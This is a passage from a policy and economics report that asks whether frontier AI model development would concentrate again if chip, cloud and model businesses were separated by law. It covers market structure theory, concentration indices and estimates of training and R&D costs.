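# Would frontier AI development concentrate again if chips, cloud and models were separated?

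## The layers of the AI industry and what separating them means

An artificial intelligence (AI) service such as a chatbot depends on a chain of suppliers that people in the industry call the AI stack. One company designs the chips, another runs the data centers that house them, another trains the model, and another builds the product that customers see. Several of the largest technology companies own parts of two or more of these layers. Some legal scholars and advocacy groups want a law that would bar a company active in one layer from owning a company in another. Such a law would change who owns the developers of AI models. It is much less clear that it would change how many developers there are, because that depends on the cost of building a model and what a developer gains from being large.

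### The four layers

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the American law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), divides the AI industry into hardware, cloud infrastructure, models and applications.

The hardware layer consists mainly of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed for images that perform many calculations at once. Nvidia designs most of the GPUs that AI developers use, with 2023 estimates of its share ranging from 80 to 95 percent. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's chips, and the makers of the smallest chips all depend on one Dutch company, ASML, for lithography machines that cost up to $200 million each. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have also designed their own AI chips, such as Google's tensor processing unit (TPU).

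Cloud companies build data centers and rent out the computers inside. In the early 2020s, Amazon Web Services led this market with more than 30 percent, followed by Microsoft's Azure with around 20 percent and then Google Cloud. Narechania and Sitaraman attribute the concentration to the cost of building data centers, network effects among users and software developers, and the difficulty of switching providers. Some business customers said they would not switch even for a 20 percent discount.

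The model layer contains the companies that train general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability available at a given date. Some developers sell access to models they keep on rented or private machines. Others publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Applications are the products that people use. When Narechania and Sitaraman were writing, for example, the ChatGPT application used OpenAI's GPT-4 model, which ran in Microsoft's cloud on chips that Nvidia designed and TSMC made.

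### How developers build a model, and what they pay for

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn a piece of text into a prediction of what comes next. Pretraining sets most of them. The developer runs an enormous body of text through the model, which predicts each following fragment, or "token", often about four characters long. The training program then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. After enough text, the model predicts "Jill" as a likely continuation of "Jack and", and "all trades" as a likely continuation of "Jack of". OpenAI trained GPT-3, from 2020, on 300 billion tokens.

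Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model attempts problems, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. A grader, often another program, scores the attempts, and training makes successful kinds of attempts more likely. The final training run is the computation that produces the released model. Developers also use a great deal of computing before it, for experiments and data generation, and the total is called R&D compute.

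Inference is the use of the finished model. Each answer takes computing time on a chip, so the cost of inference grows with the number of users. Training is a fixed cost, because the developer pays the same whether one person uses the model or a billion do. The cost of serving one more request is the marginal cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer spends $5 billion on creating a model and one cent on each answer. The average cost per answer is six cents if the model gives 100 billion answers, and one and a half cents if it gives a trillion. In the trillion-answer case, a rival with the same model and a tenth of the customers would have to charge four times as much to break even.

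How much better does a model get when its developer spends more on training? Scaling laws, which are curves that researchers fit to the results of many training runs, give an outline of the answer. In the simplest form,

error = *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

where *C* is training compute, *a* and *b* are constants, and the error is the model's error in predicting text. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2020 a value for *b* of about 0.05. With that value, ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11 percent, and a further cut of 11 percent takes ten times as much again. Returns diminish steeply, then, but over the range that researchers have measured they do not stop, and the developer with the largest budget can expect to be somewhat ahead. Two cautions apply. Prediction error is a stand-in for usefulness, and a small fall in error can go with a large gain on tasks that customers pay for. Better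 training methods also shift the whole curve, so that a given capability becomes cheaper with time.

### What a separation rule does, and what other rules do

Structural separation is a rule that forbids a company in one layer from owning or controlling a company in another. Narechania and Sitaraman give the example of the Hepburn Act of 1906. By their account, it barred railroads from carrying commodities (with one exception) from any company in which they held a stake, so that a railroad would have no reason to favor its own coal over a competitor's.

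The corresponding worry in AI is that a cloud company with its own model will favor that model. In the prospectus for its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic warned that its cloud suppliers may put their own computing needs, and those of other developers they have invested in, ahead of Anthropic's. It also warned that they may learn things about its operations that help them compete, as Lichtenberg reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026). Separation removes a cloud company's motive to favor its own model. It is also comparatively easy to enforce, since a regulator only has to establish whether a company is in the forbidden business.

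Access rules do not change ownership. Under a nondiscrimination rule, Google could keep both its cloud and its models, but it would have to serve rival developers on the terms it gives itself. Narechania and Sitaraman think this may be second best where favoritism is the problem, because someone has to inspect the company's conduct continually, and customers who depend on a supplier may be afraid to complain. Narechania's emphasis is different in *Understanding market concentration in the AI supply chain*, a shorter piece for a think tank, which recommends nondiscrimination rules as the way to deal with companies that span several layers.

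Price regulation intervenes further in the supplier's business, because an authority decides what the supplier may charge, usually to allow it a reasonable return on its investment and no more. A government could also limit size within one layer by forbidding two model developers to merge, capping a developer's share of the market, or breaking a large developer in two. These limits act directly on the number of competitors in a layer, which a separation rule does not do.

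Proposals for separation differ on which layers to divide. Narechania and Sitaraman emphasize separating the cloud from the layers above it, so that computing becomes a commodity open to all, like electricity. They leave open whether chips and cloud could stay together, since regulators may decide that designing them jointly improves service. In a later essay, *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman discusses separations between layers more generally, alongside equal-access rules, rules that make it easier to switch suppliers, and a publicly owned cloud.

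*Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market*, from the AI Now Institute, a policy research group critical of the large technology companies, lists several options for separation. These include barring cloud companies from the market for foundation models (the general-purpose models on which others build), making the technology giants sell their cloud businesses altogether, and keeping model developers out of other AI markets. Another option would bar chip designers from investing in AI developers. This goes further than a ban on running both businesses, because it also covers purely financial stakes. The list also includes making technology giants give up ownership of energy companies, and even data centers.

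### The separated industry

None of these proposals specifies exactly which companies would have to sell what, so this report uses a more detailed thought experiment. In the separated industry, chip designers, cloud companies and model developers all have different owners, and none of them holds shares in a company in another layer. Data centers belong to the cloud layer even if only their owner uses them, so model developers have to rent computing power. Cloud companies publish their prices and sell to all developers on equal terms.

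The last condition adds an access rule to the separation because, as Narechania and Sitaraman point out, a supplier with no model of its own could still favor some customers or charge others prohibitive prices. Equal terms do not mean a low price, and a developer that wants ten times the computing still pays about ten times as much. Developers can still own both models and applications, so OpenAI keeps ChatGPT.

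Google would change most. It designs TPUs, runs one of the three largest clouds and owns Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models. Its parent company, Alphabet, could keep only one of these. If it kept the cloud, Google DeepMind would become an independent company that owned Gemini, rented computing at the published price from Google Cloud or a competitor, and found its own investors. The TPU business would go to a third owner and could sell chips to any cloud. Gemini's place in Google's search engine would depend on a contract between the two companies. Amazon, which also designs chips, runs a cloud and trains models (its Nova series), would have to make the same choice.

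Anthropic is already a separate company, so for it separation is a question of who holds its shares. When it began trading on November 19, 2026, Amazon held 14.6 percent and Google 13.4 percent. Amazon also held notes that would raise its stake to 23.6 percent if it converted them all. None of this stock carries a vote, and Anthropic's seven co-founders keep control through a single special share. At the time of the IPO, a group of chip and cloud suppliers bought $26 billion of non-voting stock, of which Google and Nvidia took $10 billion each, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Microsoft, also in that group, was already an investor and had reported a $3.2 billion gain on its Anthropic investment for the quarter to June (Microsoft, 2026).

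Separation would require all of these investors to sell their stakes. A weaker rule that forbade only control would let them keep every one.

Selling the shares would leave the companies' contracts with each other in place. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Sales through the cloud companies' marketplaces brought in about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The equal-terms condition would also require Google and Amazon to offer Anthropic's competitors the same computing at the same price.

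Separation would also require Microsoft and Amazon to sell their stakes in OpenAI. Microsoft put its interest at about 25 percent in its annual report for the year to June 2026, counting the shares its investment would convert into. It had held 27 percent after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, which left a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the business, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*. Amazon has since paid $50 billion for roughly 5 percent, according to a Financial Times figure cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*.

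Microsoft would lose its shareholding but could keep a very large customer. Its commercial arrangements with OpenAI brought in $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026 and $10 billion in the following quarter, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total revenue that quarter, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). The annual figure includes payments that give Microsoft a share of OpenAI's revenue. These are hard to classify because they look like a price for services on paper but rise with OpenAI's success, much as a shareholder's return would. In a separated industry, ordinary rent would replace them.

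SpaceX is an odder case. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which develops the Grok models, merged into SpaceX in February 2026, and by June the combined company was renting large amounts of computing to Grok's competitors (Alderson, 2026, *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*). Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for a data center called Colossus 1. SpaceX had struggled to link that site to its other data centers, according to a Bloomberg account summarized in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Google agreed to pay $920 million a month (Moon, 2026, *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month*) under a contract that runs from October 2026 to June 2029 and covers about 110,000 Nvidia chips (Tech Times, 2026, *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month*).

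Rentals of AI compute made up more than half of SpaceX's revenue by late November, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). By renting to competing developers, SpaceX has already partly separated its cloud business from its models. A separation rule would complete the split by giving the data centers and Grok different owners, and Grok's developer would pay the same rates as Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

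These sales might not give any layer more competitors, because separation cuts the ties between layers without setting a minimum number of firms within each one. ASML designs no chips, rents out no computing and trains no models, so it would pass any test of separation, yet it is the only company that makes its machines. Narechania and Sitaraman suspected in 2024 that the cost of training leaves room for only a limited number of models in each class of application. Sitaraman later judged the model layer more competitive than chips or cloud, though he noted that even its newer firms had very large resources behind them. If Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the developer of Grok all stood alone and paid the same price for computing, it would still be unclear how many of them could afford to stay at the frontier and whether anyone new could join them.

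## What it would mean for model development to concentrate again

People who expect AI model development to concentrate can mean different things. Some expect one developer to end up serving everybody, while others expect only a handful to remain however large the market grows. In either case, the remaining developers might not be able to overcharge their customers, because even a company without rivals may keep its prices low if a newcomer could quickly replace it. Economists have separate concepts for these possibilities, and some fit the model layer better than others.

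### Natural monopoly

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can serve it at a lower total cost than two or more firms could. Formally, the cost function has to be subadditive. Where C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q,

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

for every way of splitting the market's output between two firms.

The hypothetical developer described earlier spends $5 billion creating a model and one cent on each answer, so creating the model and producing a trillion answers costs it $15 billion. If two developers each create an equally good model and produce half the answers, each spends $10 billion, for a total of $20 billion. The extra $5 billion is the cost of creating a second model that adds no new capabilities.

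Narechania argued in a 2022 article, *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly*, that AI has costs of this kind, since training is expensive and each further query is cheap. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that high fixed costs and low marginal costs are not enough to create a natural monopoly. Once a ping-pong ball factory is running at capacity, for example, a second firm may be able to build the next factory more cheaply than the first firm could. The analogy seems weak for models. A developer that runs out of computing power has to rent more, but it can run the same model on the new machines without training another. A second developer that trained a model of the same quality would therefore be duplicating the first developer's training costs, however much demand grew.

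Goldstein and Salib make a stronger argument when they say that the extra cost of a second developer can become unimportant, depending on the size of the fixed cost relative to demand. If the invented market grows to 100 trillion answers, a second developer still adds $5 billion, but that is half a percent of a bill of about $1 trillion. Customers might gladly pay that to have a choice of suppliers. For actual figures, Goldstein and Salib compare a speculative $1 billion for training GPT-5 with perhaps $5 billion for serving ChatGPT's users and more than $13 billion of expected revenue in 2025.

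This comparison counts a single training run and leaves out the experiments that preceded it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's resources, reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its computing in 2025 about equally between R&D and serving customers. By that measure, the fixed part, R&D, is about as large as the variable part, serving customers, and duplicating it would take a lot of computing.

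### Natural oligopoly

The calculation above takes the quality of the model as given. *Natural Oligopolies* (1983), by the economists Avner Shaked and John Sutton, analyzes markets where firms can offer products of different quality. Customers in these markets agree on which product is better but differ in how much they would pay for the improvement.

Suppose a better model costs more to create but no more to run, and every model costs one cent per answer to serve. Suppose even the least demanding customer would pay half a cent more per answer for the better of two models. The leading developer can then charge just under one and a half cents, and a rival selling a worse model at cost wins no customers. If customers differ widely, the leader earns more by raising its price and leaving the least demanding customers to a second developer, which faces the same choice about a third. The number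 of developers with any sales depends on how much customers differ, and adding more customers of the same kinds does not raise it.

The result holds only if quality comes mainly from fixed spending. If a better model also costs much more to run, thrifty customers have a reason to stay with a worse one, which leaves room for more developers. AI meets this condition only in part. Training is a fixed cost, but many newer models produce better answers by generating more text before they answer. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief of June 2026, notes that AI agents use far more tokens per task, so the effective cost of using AI may rise even as the price per token falls.

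### Contestable markets

William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig argued in *Contestable Markets and the Theory of Industry Structure* (1982) that the threat of entry can restrain even a firm with no competitors. In the invented market, a single developer giving a trillion answers breaks even at one and a half cents per answer. If it charged two cents, a newcomer with an equally good model could charge slightly less and take its customers. The incumbent knows this, so it keeps its price near one and a half cents.

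The incumbent could also wait for the newcomer to enter and then cut its price to just over one cent. The newcomer would have to leave, and entry would have been worthwhile only if it could recover most of the $5 billion it had spent. An airline that leaves a route can recover much of its investment by moving its planes to another, but a model developer mostly cannot, because few buyers want a model that competitors have overtaken. Training is therefore largely a sunk cost, and the model layer is not contestable in the strict sense.

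Computing is a less clear case. A developer that rents by the hour can stop at any time, but the largest developers sign long contracts. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), Anthropic's filings listed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and related infrastructure, and the company expects to incur about half of this by the end of 2030. A separated industry would make entry less risky if cloud companies offered computing on that scale under short contracts, but equal terms alone would not be enough.

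Economists also use "contestable" more loosely. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) take xAI's progress as a sign of how contestable the frontier is for anyone willing to spend the necessary sum. The company was founded in March 2023, and within 17 months its Grok-2 model ranked among the top three on a popular leaderboard. This is good evidence that entry was possible, but weaker evidence that the threat of entry holds prices down, since few people can put that kind of money at risk.

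### Concentration by computing, revenue and quality

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

The table shows how the index is calculated from Epoch AI's median estimates of the computing power that five leading developers used in December 2025. The estimates are expressed as multiples of the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

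| Developer | H100 equivalents | Share of the five (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4 | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8 | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4 | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16.3 | 264 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 10.0 | 101 |
| Total | 6,127,000 | 100 | 2,219 |

A score of 2,219 corresponds to four or five firms of equal size. The estimates are rough, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million. They are also a year old, and SpaceX has since rented out much of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

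The larger problem is that the calculation treats five developers as the whole market. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world had about 16 million H100 equivalents of working AI computing at the end of 2025, with considerable uncertainty about how quickly buyers install their chips. The five developers had about 38 percent of that total, and on this measure they contribute only about 330 points to the index. Much of the rest probably served recommendation systems, smaller model developers, open-weight models and AI for images or biology.

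The right total to use depends on the question. Comparing the five with each other helps in judging who could train the next frontier model. The world total is more useful for judging whether a newcomer could find chips to rent, and it suggests that the leaders had not cornered the supply. That may not last. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's AI computing, and their computing grows a third faster than the world total. Their share would reach 40 percent in two and a half years and about 80 percent within five.

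Revenue is more concentrated than computing. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts annual revenue as of August 2026, extrapolated from recent months, at more than $40 billion for OpenAI and about $65 billion for Anthropic. It cites an estimate by Exponential View, a research newsletter, that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion. The two companies thus had a little over half the market. They alone contribute about 1,450 points to a concentration index for the whole market, compared with 330 for all five developers in the corresponding calculation for computing. Every other company devoted mainly to developing models had revenue below $1 billion a year when last measured. This excludes Google and Meta, whose revenue from models is hard to separate from their other revenue.

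China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to an October estimate listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

Anthropic's annual revenue rate had reached about $81 billion by the end of October, and OpenAI's was heading for about $70 billion in November, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). Part of Anthropic's lead comes from a difference in accounting. When customers buy through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full price as revenue, while OpenAI records only the share the cloud company passes on, as You and Bye explain.

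Concentration can also be measured by counting the developers near the top in quality, but the count depends on how near they have to be. In September 2023 GPT-4 was well ahead of all other models. A year later 14 companies had surpassed the original GPT-4, and Korinek and Vipra calculate that users comparing answers from the best and fifth-best models would have preferred the best only about 57 percent of the time. In November 2026 the best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic were level on Epoch AI's capability index. Parekh calls the frontier a two-horse race, but comparing two companies doesn't show how far behind a third is.

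By the OECD's more generous count, the number of companies developing language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. Over three years, the number of companies on what it calls the economic frontier rose from two to eight. A model is on this frontier if no other offers the same quality at a lower price, so a cheap model of middling quality can qualify, and the eight are not all close to the best. The OECD describes the market as "highly oligopolistic" but also contested, because a model usually stays on the frontier for only a few months. That turnover includes established companies overtaking each other as well as newcomers arriving, and only the newcomers are evidence of open entry.

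### The argument for few developers

The case that separation would still leave few model developers has five premises:

1. Staying at the frontier takes very large fixed spending.
2. That spending rises with the market, so growth makes no room for more developers.
3. Followers with cheaper models cannot take enough of the frontier's customers.
4. Talent and usage widen a lead.
5. None of this depends on owning chips or cloud services.

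Therefore, a separated model layer ends with few firms.

The number of developers the market can support depends on how their fixed costs compare with what customers pay. Suppose that customers pay developers a total of $40 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and that staying at the frontier costs each developer $10 billion a year. Four developers can break even. If the market doubles and the cost of staying at the frontier doesn't change, eight can. If that cost doubles too, there is still room for only four. High fixed costs therefore keep the number of developers small in a growing market only if they rise with it, and a large training bill at one moment is little evidence that they will.

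Even then, the limit applies only to developers at the frontier. If many customers were satisfied with a somewhat older model at a tenth of the price, developers selling such models would share the market, and the leaders might struggle to pay for their research.

The premise about talent and usage mainly affects which developers are among the few. If it is true, the leader in one year has an advantage in the next, and an oligopoly could shrink towards a monopoly. Otherwise, there could still be only four developers every year, but a different four each time, which is much less worrying.

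If chips and clouds are irrelevant, the conclusion about today's industry also applies to a separated one. The claim that they are irrelevant has some initial support, because OpenAI and Anthropic reached the top while owning very little of the hardware they use. But both took large investments from cloud companies, which separation rules would forbid, so their rise does not show that a developer could do the same without such backers.

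### Who accepts which premises

Narechania accepts the argument's points about fixed costs and usage. According to Goldstein and Salib, Narechania argues in a 2022 article that the first application in a market gathers data from its customers before any competitor can. Narechania describes a natural monopoly, but the argument here requires only that few firms will survive. Narechania also concedes that the fixed costs of software look modest beside those of a power plant and an electric grid, and that products that differ enough, such as song recommenders with different tastes, can coexist in one market.

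Korinek and Vipra defend more of the argument, and they have kept the same main concern even as their assessment of the current market has changed. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) found a strong tendency towards concentration at a time when OpenAI was far ahead. In their 2024 working paper, they described fierce competition, with prices that barely covered the cost of running the models. The final version, *Concentrating intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025), still identifies economies of scale and scope that may lead to greater concentration. The economies of scope arise because one model can serve many industries, so a developer spreads its fixed cost over all of them.

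Korinek and Vipra argue that fierce competition now can still give way to concentration later. In many digital platform markets, entrants lost money for years, each hoping to be the one that survived, until a shake-out left one or a few. If prices cover only the cost of running a model, developers can't recover the cost of training it, and some eventually have to leave. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026. Such a drop could come from a healthy competitive market or from the period before a shake-out, and better technology also accounts for some of it.

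Korinek and Vipra do not accept every premise. They argue that as the frontier becomes more expensive, a market of a given size supports fewer developers, but the market is growing too, and they consider it unclear whether costs or the market will grow faster. They accept that frontier developers attract the best researchers and that newcomers have to pay a premium to hire them away. They are more cautious about usage, because they do not think user data is the main source of better models. They worry more that a developer with the best internal model will use it to build the next one faster.

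They also treat the tipping of the model market and integration with chip or cloud companies as distinct but overlapping routes to concentration. Separation would block integration, but the market could still tip through economies of scale, user habit and the use of AI to build better AI, which is roughly the premise about chips and clouds.

Goldstein and Salib reject most of the argument. They regard fixed costs as small relative to demand and expect cheaper followers to catch up quickly as long as current training patterns hold. They also call user data irrelevant to a first approximation. They deliberately leave chips and cloud services out of their analysis, so it applies quite directly to a separated industry.

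Goldstein and Salib count roughly four developers at the leading edge, however, and do not predict a large number. They think this degree of concentration may be close to ideal, because temporary profits reward innovation before followers compete them away. In a future they sketch for 2045, four leading AI companies each have $10 trillion in annual revenue but keep only around 1 percent of it as profit. Their combined revenue is about 6 percent of a much larger world economy. A market divided equally among four firms would have an HHI of 2,500, well into the "highly concentrated" range, but on Goldstein and Salib's assumptions the firms would still have no power over prices.

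The two sides therefore disagree less about the number of frontier developers than their papers' titles suggest. They disagree mainly about whether customers could turn to another supplier. Four companies might also be hard to sustain in the 2045 scenario, where Goldstein and Salib suppose that prices cover little more than the energy and computing needed to run the models. At such prices, each company would have to fund its next model from its profit of about $100 billion, unless someone else paid. If developing that model cost more, the four could not all stay at the frontier.

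### Costs and interchangeability

The argument involves two separate questions: how much it costs to build a competitive model, and how readily customers will switch models. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) uses them to set out four scenarios for the AI market.

| | Models are interchangeable | Models differ in ways customers value |
|---|---|---|
| Low capital barriers | Generic AI | Specialized Frontiers |
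| High capital barriers | Brent Crude AI | Big AI |

In Generic AI, costs fall, many companies catch up, and models become like medicines whose patents have expired. In Brent Crude AI, named after a standard grade of oil, one company's output is as good as another's, but production is so expensive that only very large companies can take part. In Specialized Frontiers, size no longer determines who leads, and different developers stay ahead in different fields, helped by data that others lack. In Big AI, each generation of models needs more computing, data and money than the one before, and the best models have no close substitute.

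The five-premise argument fits Big AI best. But its conclusion, that few developers remain, also holds in Brent Crude AI, where customers are not attached to any one developer. Customers there would be at risk less from depending on one supplier than from a few developers avoiding price competition. If those developers did compete hard, some would fail to recover their costs and even fewer would remain.

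Specialized Frontiers has the opposite pattern. The HHI across all models could be low because there are many developers. But a hospital that needs a model for reading scans, for example, might find only one worth buying, and the HHI for that market alone would be close to 10,000. A count of developers would not show this, nor would it show the competition among a few very similar suppliers.

Gahntz argues that the difference should matter to investors too, because only under Big AI could the leading developers collect the oligopoly profits that would justify their valuations. They were not reporting such profits in the third quarter of 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that Anthropic's revenue rose to $17 billion but the company returned to an operating loss. The loss is hard to interpret, since a developer with considerable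 power over its prices could also lose money by spending heavily on future models.

The revenue figures are a better clue to whether models are interchangeable. Two developers take more than half of all spending, even though dozens of others sell language models, some at much lower prices. That would be strange if customers regarded most models as equivalent. Many customers evidently see a difference worth paying for, although habit and convenience may explain part of the spending pattern. There is less sign of a difference between the two leaders, whose best public models have the same measured capability and list price. The market may therefore resemble Brent Crude AI at the top and Big AI for everyone trying to catch up.

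## What it costs to stay at the frontier

The premise that staying at the frontier takes very large fixed spending is about what a developer has to spend each year on creating models, however much it sells. Published figures for the cost of AI development range from about $5 million, for one Chinese model, to about $900 billion, for Anthropic's contracts with its suppliers, but neither figure measures that annual fixed cost.

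### The main items in a developer's budget

R&D compute goes to the final training run, the experiments before it, and models that the developer never releases. A developer also pays for staff and for serving users, and only the cost of serving users varies with sales.

Epoch AI has broken down the 2025 spending of Anthropic and two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The table shows each item in millions of dollars and as a share of total expenses.

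| | Anthropic, full year | MiniMax, January to September | Z.ai, January to June |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 4,100 (42%) | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) |
| Serving users | 2,700 (28%) | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) |
| Staff | 2,900 (30%), including other costs | 48 (15%) | 72 (23%) |
| Other | included under staff | 86 (27%) | 48 (15%) |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |

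The Chinese figures come from the companies' stock market filings. Those for Anthropic are less certain because they come from press reports of its projections in December 2025, although the revenue projection was close to the $4.6 billion Anthropic later reported (IANS, *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue*, 2026).

R&D compute was the largest expense at all three companies. On an annual basis, Anthropic spent about 11 times as much on it as Z.ai and 22 times as much as MiniMax. But the smaller companies spent more relative to revenue, because their sales were so low. R&D compute equaled 91 percent of revenue at Anthropic, 2.7 times revenue at MiniMax and 6.8 times revenue at Z.ai.

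### From operations to dollars

Developers rarely publish the cost of a training run, so researchers estimate it from the number of arithmetic operations the run required. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI study, use this formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can theoretically perform per second, and utilization is the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice. Multiplying by 3,600 converts operations per second to operations per hour.

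DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, makes a good worked example because the company published the main inputs in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. The model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so the run needed about

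6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800 chip and did much of the arithmetic at low precision, for which Denain and Wu assume a peak speed of 1.513 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. With utilization of 25 percent, the run would take

3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (1.513 × 10¹⁵ × 0.25 × 3,600) ≈ 2.4 million chip-hours.

At $2 per chip-hour, the estimated 2.4 million chip-hours would cost about $4.8 million. DeepSeek's own count was 2.79 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at the same price, so the estimate is reasonably close.

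Estimates for most models can't be checked this way, and the inputs are very uncertain. Denain and Wu allow for utilization of 15 to 35 percent in pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Across those ranges, the estimate for DeepSeek-V3 runs from $2.6 million to $12 million. The cost of reinforcement learning is even harder to estimate, because chips work less efficiently when a model is generating text. Denain and Wu give a utilization range of 5 to 20 percent for it in their main text and 1 to 10 percent in their appendix. This difference matters because halving utilization doubles the estimated cost.

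### How fast the cost of a single run has grown

*How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard historical estimate. It covers 45 models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. It counts the cost of each final training run as electricity plus the share of the hardware's value that the run used up. This cost had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016 (95 percent confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1). Over eight years, that rate multiplies the cost by about 1,100, while the ends of the interval give roughly 260 and 8,500.

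Cottier and colleagues also priced the same runs at cloud rental rates. Costs grew at a similar rate, 2.6 times a year, but were about twice as high on average. The researchers prefer the lower figures for today's industry, where many developers train on hardware they own. In the separated industry every developer would have to rent, so the higher figures would be the better guide, although a large customer could probably negotiate a discount.

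The study estimated the whole cost of developing GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B, including experiments and researchers' pay. Hardware accounted for 47 to 67 percent, staff for 29 to 49 percent and energy for the small remainder. Researchers' pay is therefore part of the fixed cost, though the reasons it is so high belong under the premise about talent.

Cottier and colleagues expected the largest training runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if costs kept growing 2.4 times a year. More recently, Denain and Wu estimated that OpenAI spent about $500 million on all its final training runs in 2024, including the one for GPT-4.5. At the same growth rate, that total would reach nearly $3 billion in 2026, only about 6 percent of the roughly $50 billion that Epoch AI reports OpenAI has committed to spend on computing that year.

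### The research behind the run

Most R&D compute goes to work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu compared the estimated cost of the final runs at three companies with each company's total spending on R&D compute. They took the totals for MiniMax and Z.ai from documents the companies published when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and the total for OpenAI from an earlier Epoch AI estimate. Because a developer pays for a model some months before releasing it, they matched each period's spending with models released up to a quarter later.

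| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These percentages are less precise than they look. Much of MiniMax's share depends on a single video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. When Denain and Wu exclude the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 6.4 to 23.5 percent, but this is too low because they could not remove Hailuo's research costs from the total. Z.ai's share may be too high because its R&D figure mainly covers payments to outside computing suppliers and excludes the cost of hardware it owns.

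The shares also refer to spending rather than computing operations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a long final run does, because researchers wait between runs, fix errors and restart failed jobs. Final runs could therefore account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

Even with these uncertainties, final runs were a minority of R&D compute at all three companies. The fixed cost of staying at the frontier is therefore several times the price of a final training run, because a developer also has to pay for finding out what works. Followers might save money by learning from the leaders which methods work and skipping many of the experiments. Final runs would then take up a larger share of their R&D compute. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu rightly draw no firm conclusion from three companies.

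DeepSeek reported that training V3 cost $5.6 million, but said in the same technical report that this excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries, and it values the chips at an assumed rental price rather than what DeepSeek paid for them. If the final run took the same share of R&D compute as at the other three companies, R&D compute for V3 would have cost roughly $25 million to $58 million. This range is only an illustration, since nobody outside DeepSeek knows the actual share. The $5.6 million is a good estimate of what it would cost to rent the chips and repeat the run once with a training program and data already known to work, which a new developer would not have.

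### What OpenAI and Anthropic spend

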